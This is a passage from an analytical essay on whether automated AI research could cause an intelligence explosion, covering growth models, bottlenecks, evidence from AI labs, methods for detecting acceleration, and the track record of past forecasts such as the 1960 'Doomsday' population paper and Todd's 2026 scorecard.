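A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months, but a poor one for ten years. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek dropped this assumption in the 2026 model whose simulated singularity arrives within six years. Their model includes a network of research sectors, in which discoveries in one raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up software research. They call this the technological feedback loop. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

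So the software loop could be too weak to explode by itself but still explode with help from growing computing power. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That growth depends on enormous investments, which people will keep making only if they remain profitable.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that, considered alone, the software feedback loop has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, the chip technology loop about 65 percent, and the chip production loop about 80 percent. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense because automated factories could build more factories without new ideas. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, since they need construction, machinery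 and supply chains. An explosion that depended on them would give people years more warning than one that needed only software.

### Weak links

So far, effort has been a single quantity in the research production function, which means that enough weak researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

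In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead modeled the effects of AI by dividing work into tasks that all have to be done. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the ones that machines cannot do hold back everything else, however fast the machines get. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so if it became free and unlimited but people still had to do everything else as before, the country would be only about 2 percent richer. Aghion and his coauthors nonetheless found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for ideas.

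Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used seventy years of American data to estimate how much weak links matter. They found that machines' productivity at a given task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in private-sector productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

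Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even that explosion is slow, because the remaining weak links limit growth until machines take them over. The numbers are preliminary. To find out which tasks firms had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

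The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an explosion in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argued that it would require information technology to substitute easily for ordinary inputs such as labour. An economy approaching a singularity should show signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Economic growth, the broadest sign, has not changed since. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes American growth as stable at roughly 2 percent a year, as it has been for 150 years.

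Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the economy was not already exploding. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy and could accelerate for a year or more before national statistics showed it. The general reply to the weak-links objection is that the effect of weak links depends on how fast they disappear. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario is consistent with this. The two groups' dates are decades apart mainly because they assume very different speeds of automation, one based on recent trends in AI and the other on decades of economic history.

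### Can more tasks make up for slow efficiency?

Tadepalli's model assumes that AI research itself has weak links, and it separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more and more tasks.

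In the model, research productivity also has a limit at each stage of automation. The limit depends on how easily tasks can replace each other. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about this, if AI had unlimited computing power but could do only half the research tasks, and people concentrated on the rest, research could be at most about six times as productive as it is with people alone. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the limits would be two times and ten times.

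Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. On these figures, capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency, with its ratio of 1.07, barely meets the requirement.

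Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, and an explosion happened in 49 percent of the runs. The ranges only reflect how far existing estimates disagree, so, as Tadepalli says, this figure is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs.

The estimate for capability may be too generous. It assumes that a system which can do tasks of a certain length can do every shorter one, and it uses 96 test tasks to represent how researchers spend their time. A system that can write software for three days without help might still be unable to choose a question worth studying, even if a researcher could do so in an afternoon. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. If those are in short supply, an explosion is less likely than the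 simulation suggests.

### Research that has to happen in order

Jones's equation has another weakness. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which makes explosions look too easy. With unlimited researchers, the equation implies that progress would be instant, but some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and people have to wait for experiments to finish. Economists have tested the equation on economies where research grew by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

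Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if better technology raises the limit on how much work can run in parallel. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises more slowly than technology, automation may give faster exponential growth without endless acceleration. In that case, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Ord's work on generation times also suggests that a singularity is harder to reach than the economists' equations imply.

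Training is the clearest example of a slow step, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time either could save.

Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models need less human-written text where a computer can check their answers. This is partly true of AI research, since an agent can change a program and see whether it runs faster, but much less true of biology. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are extremely good at improving AI but much less capable in a hospital laboratory.

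### Max More's "surge"

The philosopher Max More accepted in 1998 that human-level AI would come, but expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. He doubted that human-level AI would quickly build something much better, since human scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it. He also doubted that even a sudden leap in intelligence would transform the world quickly, because a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become noticeably more productive.

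More's doubt about human-level AI is weaker now than when he raised it. He wrote that the effects would depend on how many such machines there were and how far they outperformed people. A company that could run millions of artificial researchers would be in a very different position from a handful of scientists studying the brain. Developers can also copy software, and edit and retest it within hours, which people can't do with their brains.

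The other doubt is still strong for the economy as a whole, and Jones's weak links support it. But research on AI software happens largely inside a few companies' computers and needs far less cooperation from the outside world than building houses or treating patients. There could therefore be an intelligence explosion in the laboratories while the rest of the economy surges, or even grows at close to its normal rate.

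### Evidence from the laboratories

By mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. Li and colleagues, who report the figure, warn that it measures activity rather than useful research. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistake adds a full working day to the total. OpenAI had also acquired more computing power over the period, and OpenAI itself reported that people still had to steer the work.

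Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring automation. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If tasks could not replace each other at all, making that 26 percent instant would speed up the whole by at most 35 percent. The rise is more striking than the level, because if the share kept climbing at anything like that rate, the remaining human work would shrink within a year or two to the point where weak links matter much less. That rate may not last, because companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first.

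The quality of research done by AI is uneven. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. AI has beaten human experts on one AI safety research problem, and in some settings it is better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

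Checking can become a bottleneck too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and had to withdraw three the next day because of a sign error. Many of the others came with computer-checkable proofs, but most results in AI research have no such proof, so researchers have to spend time and computing power finding out which ones are sound. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

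In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. Predictions diverged beyond that point, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

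These interviews are better evidence about the arguments than about how common each view is. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject matters were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The definition participants heard also described an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth", which arguably describes AI progress already, so some people who accepted the idea may have had in mind something much milder than a growth rate that keeps rising.

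### How far it could go

Even if r starts above 1, it cannot stay there forever, because chips can do only a limited amount of useful work however good the software is. The further away that limit is, the faster progress can get. With Chan and colleagues' values, progress reaches ten times today's pace once software is about 360 times as efficient. If software could improve only a hundredfold, progress would reach only about six times today's pace. The peak would probably be lower still, since returns would presumably fall as software approached the limit.

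Davidson and Houlden allowed for uncertainty about this limit, the initial jump in speed and later returns. They estimated a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. That would be dramatic for anyone trying to regulate AI, but it is far short of an infinite rate of progress. The estimate also covers only AI, and how much everything else changed would depend on bottlenecks outside the laboratories.

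### Where forecasters should look

Bottlenecks make the speed of AI progress easier to forecast, because the slowest step sets the pace and many slow steps are easy to watch. If thousands of quantities all mattered equally, forecasting would be nearly hopeless. But if experiments turn out to need huge numbers of chips, the chip supply will limit progress, and outsiders can estimate that supply a year or two in advance because factories and data centres take years to build.

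They can also show which measurements would help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because the best data belong to the companies. An explosion could therefore be much harder for the public to foresee than for a few hundred employees. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports, including how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

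Better data would still leave some of the timing uncertain, especially if r is close to 1. Weak links also make past growth a poor guide, because growth can look ordinary for decades and then accelerate sharply when machines take over the last important human tasks. A forecaster who knows which tasks are left is more likely to anticipate this than one who extrapolates from past national income.

National income could also be a misleading guide to danger, because AI's risks may grow quickly even if the economy grows slowly. Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since damaging a single link can do great harm. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to growth, yet it could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

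## Dating and detecting an explosion while it is under way

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the returns ratio is above 1. The smooth growth equation then gives a single date when software efficiency becomes infinite. With the averages that Chan, Winter and their co-authors used, and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, that date comes after 16.7 months. But research doesn't progress smoothly, and Li and colleagues worked out how the date changes when improvements come one at a time, at random.

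### Improvements that arrive at random

In the model, improvements arrive at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, so a long wait doesn't make the next one any more likely to come soon. Each improvement multiplies capability by a fixed amount, and higher capability makes the next one arrive sooner on average. If each improvement doubles capability, each wait is on average 76 percent as long as the one before. The average waits are then 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on, and add up to 19 months.

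The date is a mathematical singularity, so the model must have failed by then at the latest. The randomness affects when the singularity comes, but whether it comes still depends only on whether the returns ratio is above 1.

The date varies more when each improvement is larger. If each one raises capability by 1 percent, short and long waits largely cancel out, and there is a 90 percent chance that the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles capability, the first few waits make up most of the total, and the 90 percent range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

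### Why the forecast never gets relatively sharper

If each improvement doubles capability and an observer knows every number in the model, the expected time left is 4.22 times the current average doubling time. There is a 5 percent chance that the time left is less than 2.1 doubling times and a 5 percent chance that it is more than 7.1.

These figures stay the same throughout the explosion. Each improvement shortens all the later waits by the same proportion, 24 percent on average, so the time left and the uncertainty about it shrink together. The range from 2.1 to 7.1 doubling times spans 22 months when doublings take 4.5 months, five months when they take one month, and five weeks when they take a week.

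The observer would also have to keep changing the forecast. At the start, the expected date is month 19. If the first doubling takes one month, the expected date becomes about month 15.5, and if it takes ten months, about month 24.5. Each day without a doubling moves the forecast a day later.

This result supports the claim that the date is unknown. Better data can't remove the uncertainty, because the observer already knows everything except when the next improvements will arrive. But the result counts against the claim that forecasts have no skill, since a range that contains the true date nine times in ten is useful even if its upper end is more than three times its lower end. The result doesn't show whether the world after an explosion is unknowable, because the model doesn't describe that world.

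Suppose a response takes twelve months and people want a 95 percent chance of finishing it before the singularity. They have to start while 2.148 times the current doubling time is still at least twelve months, which means while doublings take at least 5.6 months. If they waited until the expected time left was twelve months, doublings would take 2.8 months, and they would be too late slightly more than half the time.

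In this illustration, the doubling time on the first day is 4.5 months. A twelve-month response that began that day would have a 14 percent chance of being late, so a cautious government would have to begin before AI had fully taken over the research. It could write a rule in advance that triggers the response at a given doubling time instead of on a calendar date.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

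So far the observer has known that progress is accelerating, but Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could find this out. Their observer records the waits between improvements from the beginning and knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next if the process were explosive. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once whether the waits are getting shorter or staying the same on average. The table shows how many improvements are needed to limit the chance of error in either direction to 5 percent.

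| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left | 90% range for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubles capability | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| Multiplies capability by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

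Small improvements give an earlier warning because there are more waits between improvements to compare. After 130 improvements of 1 percent, capability is only 3.6 times its starting level and progress is 1.7 times as fast, compared with 512 times and 11 times after nine doublings.

The evidence grows with roughly the cube of the number of improvements, because each new wait adds an observation and is also further from what steady growth would produce. If each improvement sped up the next by only an eighth as much, the observer would therefore need about four times as many improvements to decide, rather than eight times. Progress would have accelerated less by then, and more of the explosion would still lie ahead.

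Ten months is enough time to pass a law like the EU's amendment to its AI Act, which took eight months. Seven weeks, the average time left in the case of doublings, is too short for almost any law. The results therefore support the claim that institutions would be late, most strongly if progress comes in large steps.

People could use the warning to delay the singularity. In the model, moving half of the AI workforce from improving AI to other work would multiply the remaining time by about 2.6, so ten months would become 26 and seven weeks would become about four months. If doubling the workforce only doubled the speed of progress, the remaining time would double. Moving a fixed share only delays the singularity. To prevent it, the share would have to keep rising, to 47 percent at ten times the starting capability and 85 percent at a thousand times. Growth would then be exponential. Li and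 colleagues add that even moving these workers to AI oversight wouldn't guarantee safety, because the difficulty of improving oversight might grow faster than the extra workers could make up for.

The test makes the observer's task easier than it would be in practice. If the starting rate is unknown, the observer probably needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though the paper doesn't prove this. With 1 percent improvements, the decision would then come after about nine months, with seven and a half left. If the effect of each improvement is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements guarantees a low error rate. The test also assumes that the observer decides only once and knows that any acceleration began when the record did. Repeating the test after every improvement would cause more false alarms, and a real explosion might begin at any time.

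### The long tail of late dates

Nobody knows the growth exponent either, and this uncertainty raises the chance of a very late date more than the randomness of research does. In the smooth equation, the time to the singularity is inversely proportional to p − 1, where p is the exponent. At the starting pace in this illustration, the singularity is 1.4 years away if the exponent is 1.39, 5.4 years away if it is 1.1, and 54 years away if it is 1.01.

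Suppose an observer can't rule out exponents barely above 1. The singularity is more than ten years away only if the exponent lies in a narrow band just above 1. It is more than twenty years away only if the exponent lies in a band half as wide, which is about half as probable. So for distant dates, each doubling of the wait reduces the chance of an even longer wait by only about half.

Li and colleagues illustrated this with a published range for the returns ratio, from 0.73 to 2.09. Under the probability distribution they assumed over that range, there is a 74 percent chance that a singularity happens. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4 percent chance that it takes more than ten. By the same pattern, the chance that it takes more than twenty years is nearly 4 percent.

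The average wait is infinite, even though a singularity is certain in all of these cases. Waits between ten and twenty years add a certain amount to the average. Waits between twenty and forty years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add about as much again, as does each further doubling, and the total grows without limit. A forecaster could not give a sensible expected date, but could still give the median and the chance of a singularity within five years.

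The long tail of possible dates for the singularity comes from uncertainty about the exponent, which better measurements of research effort and efficiency would reduce. They can't reduce the uncertainty that remains when the exponent is known. In that case, if improvements are doublings, the singularity comes within 32 months in 95 percent of cases.

### What a stretch of measurements can show

Ord doubts that measurements could settle whether growth will reach a singularity, because the answer depends partly on levels of ability that nobody has observed. Suppose researchers found that every 1 percent gain in capability had made progress about 1.4 percent faster, a ratio economists call an elasticity. In the smooth equation, growth would reach a singularity if the elasticity stayed at 1.4, but the elasticity might fall to 0.8 just beyond the range the researchers have seen.

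The detection test avoids this problem by allowing only steady growth or growth in which every improvement speeds up the next by the same known factor. Its error rates don't apply to a process that accelerates for a year and then stops accelerating. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the exponent constant and leave out shortages of chips and data, and they present their dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

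Ord's argument is decisive about whether growth would eventually reach a singularity, but it matters less to a government trying to forecast the next year. An elasticity that has held over the last five doublings is a fallible but reasonable guide to the next one or two, and those doublings could be disruptive whatever happens later. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, both for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

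### What real observers can measure

The observer in the model sees every important improvement as it happens. Real observers see only papers, experiments and new AI models. A company may make hundreds of small improvements and release them together in one AI model, so outsiders have far fewer events to learn from than the company's employees do. Outsiders may also count an improvement that later turns out not to work.

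Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, offer another way to detect a change of pace. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress to test how soon their method would detect it. With moderate noise in the scores, detection took two to three months. Noise affected the detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did, and an eightfold increase in noise made it about four times as long.

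The method's weakness is false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, the method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. If real doublings of the pace happened in one period out of ten and the method caught all of them, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

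In the real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024. This doesn't show that AI had begun to speed up its own development. They attribute much of the unexpectedly fast progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A single new technique can raise the pace to a new steady level, but in an explosion the pace would keep rising.

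Some companies have made rates of progress part of their safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for automated research at three of them. Anthropic's was a doubling of the rate of progress that could plausibly be due to automation. OpenAI's was a full model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's required AI to have accelerated progress "substantially". The paper proposes a minimum test that all three could accept, which is whether a company's models have improved at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. The rate was about 2.7 times the trend for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

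Such a test measures how fast progress was before the newest model could help with research, so the current pace may already be higher. The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If test scores rose by the same amount with each doubling of capability, then in the smooth version of the illustration a three-month average would reach five times the starting pace only about two months before the singularity. A threshold of five times the trend is therefore a reasonable way to define an explosion, but it would give little advance warning.

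Evidence about the causes of an explosion might arrive sooner than evidence of its effects. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how the companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes on equipment instead of people. Staff surveys could add estimates of how much AI speeds up the work. None of these measures is reliable alone, and existing data have large gaps. For instance, most benchmarks test programming but not the choice of what to study.

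Even complete data on automation could be misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies might have to automate an increasing share of their research just to keep progress at its present pace, as ideas get harder to find. In that case, the share of work done by AI could rise quickly with no explosion under way. Buying many more chips could also speed up progress, even if AI did none of the research. The strongest sign of an explosion would be AI doing more of the research while progress keeps getting faster and the company's computing power grows no faster than before.

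## How past forecasts of accelerating change turned out

Long before anyone could measure AI progress, people fitted accelerating curves to history and used them to predict when future changes would happen. Some of the predicted dates have passed. If acceleration itself makes the future unpredictable, these forecasts should have failed mostly where change was fastest, and in ways that nobody could have corrected.

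### Infinite population by November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them, the curve that comes from a growth exponent above 1:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

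As the year approaches 2026.87, the formula's divisor shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The curve typically differed from population estimates by about 7 percent, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years. The exact day, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, was mostly a joke. For the day before, the formula gives some 60 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each.

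Animals in a crowded space compete, so their numbers level off. The authors based the curve on the argument that people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might become better at supporting itself and grow faster still. Li and colleagues trace growth models with a finite-time singularity back at least to this paper.

The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

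| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 72% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked good. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, an American systems scientist, published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Population fell below the forecast curve at about that time, and by 2000 the gap was obvious.

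But twenty years earlier, by the mid-1970s, the growth rate was already lower than the formula required, and it was falling when it should have been rising. The total stayed above the curve only because it had started about a tenth above it. In 1987 the forecast for the total was still about 7 percent too low, and someone who checked only that figure might have concluded that doomsday was coming early. The growth rate was 1.8 percent that year, and the formula required 2.5, so anyone who compared the two could have told that the mechanism had stopped working.

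Population growth slowed mainly because women went from having about five children each in the 1960s to a little over two now, as more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread. The Illinois researchers had written that people could hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children, though they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. A physics blog's *End of the world in 2026?* instead blames the model's lack of any limit on resources. Such limits are the textbook reason for growth to level off, but they don't fit this case very well, because people were on average better fed in 2000 than in 1960.

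Their forecast was also conditional. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two thousand years, but growth did not continue that way. The margin of five and a half years covered only the scatter of the data around the curve and left out the far more important possibility that the curve was the wrong one. The same blog post points out that a doomsday around 2100, with 1.17 in place of 0.99, also fits the data reasonably well. This change lowers the growth exponent only from about 2.0 to 1.9 but delays the date by more than seventy years.

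In 1958, United Nations demographers also forecast world population, projecting about 6.3 billion people for 2000, roughly 2 percent too many. They had some luck, because their errors for different regions partly cancelled out. They worked from births, deaths and ages rather than extending a curve through the total. So world population in 2000 was quite predictable in 1960, during the fastest population growth in history, but the hyperbola was a bad way to predict it.

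### Longer curves through thinner data

Later writers repeated the exercise with more history. In the best-known version, published in 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. As Ord summarises it, Kremer found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time, as hyperbolic growth requires. Kremer was explaining the past and did not predict a date. His full model also has fertility fall once people become rich enough, which allows for the slowdown that the Illinois curve missed.

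Kremer had one piece of evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced and the most densely populated, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This supports the idea that population drives innovation, although four regions are a small sample and they differed in much besides size, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

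A later fit, by Johansen and Sornette in 2001, put the singularity around 2052. In 2020, David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over 12,000 years and got a median date of 2047. He did not take this date literally. Output had grown faster in the 19th century than his model predicted, and more slowly since about 1970. When he added depletable natural resources to the model, output could collapse as well as explode. He concluded only that the economy's long-run path may be much less stable than a century of steady growth suggests.

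In 2000, Hanson proposed instead that history consists of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. The hunting economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. The first jump multiplied the growth rate by nearly 300 and the second by 60. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that another such period would begin within a century.

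The hyperbola and the jumps fit the distant past about equally well, but they imply different things about the recent past. If growth followed a hyperbola, it would have kept speeding up since 1960. Instead, world output growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent recently, which counts against the hyperbola. Hanson's account predicts steady growth between jumps. But it rests on only two jumps, and a forecaster who accepts it can't predict the next one from growth figures alone.

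All of these fits rely on weak early data. Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, and modern estimates range from about 170 to 400 million. The Illinois formula gives 95 million, well below that range. Estimates of output are worse, since scholars often built them by multiplying a guessed population by an assumed income. They also filled some gaps by assuming smooth growth, so a smooth curve fitted to the figures partly reflects that assumption. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that figures from before about 1500 are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that one exceptional change, the Industrial Revolution, could explain most of the pattern. If Garfinkel is right, these curves failed as forecasts partly because they never described the past well.

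### Dates for machine intelligence

The writers who popularised the singularity also gave dates, based mostly on the growth of computing power and their own judgement. In 1965, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century. None did, but his wording left up to an even chance of being wrong, so this one miss tells us little about his judgement. However, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a similar mistaken forecast the same year, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

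Vinge's forecast has held up better. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he expected it to arrive between 2005 and 2030. The thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, when the best chatbots could pass a bar exam but still made elementary mistakes. The 2030 deadline is four years away, and few people would now call it absurd. AI systems are already better than nearly all people at mathematics and programming, though they are less reliable at long, messy tasks.

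Kurzweil's forecasts are the most specific of the three. For more than twenty years he has predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor 10,000 dollars that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by the end of 2029. In that test, judges interview each candidate for two hours. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, ran a much easier five-minute version, and their judges took one chatbot for the human 73 percent of the time.

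Kurzweil's nearer-term forecasts did worse. He wrote in 1999 that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text to computers. In 2020, volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong checked his forecasts for 2019 and judged most of them false. The misses were mostly things that engineers could more or less build but that most people had not adopted. Kurzweil forecast the price of computing much better than he forecast how people would use it.

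### Todd's scorecard

Forecasts from the past few years are easier to score, because the forecasters gave numbers and short deadlines. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of these forecasts, including some of his own, with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table shows some of them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

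| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
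| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the other forecasters on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030. *AI 2027*, in the last row, is a scenario from 2025 that many readers dismissed as wildly aggressive. By its authors' count, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. That makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, though it underestimated revenue.

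Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their forecasts of six months as six to 18 months.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, 28 years early, by showing that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

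A similar surprise came earlier, in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and specialists had given it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have scored.

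Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on national income or employment. Todd's own guess for AI revenue at the end of 2026, 225 billion dollars, may turn out too high. The overall record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions, and of the five it had settled by September, only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People whose predictions make headlines tend to choose early dates, so a list of prominent predictions will contain more early dates. Todd relies mostly on panels and surveys, which are better evidence of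 what informed people believed, though he also chose which questions to discuss.

### What the panels expect now

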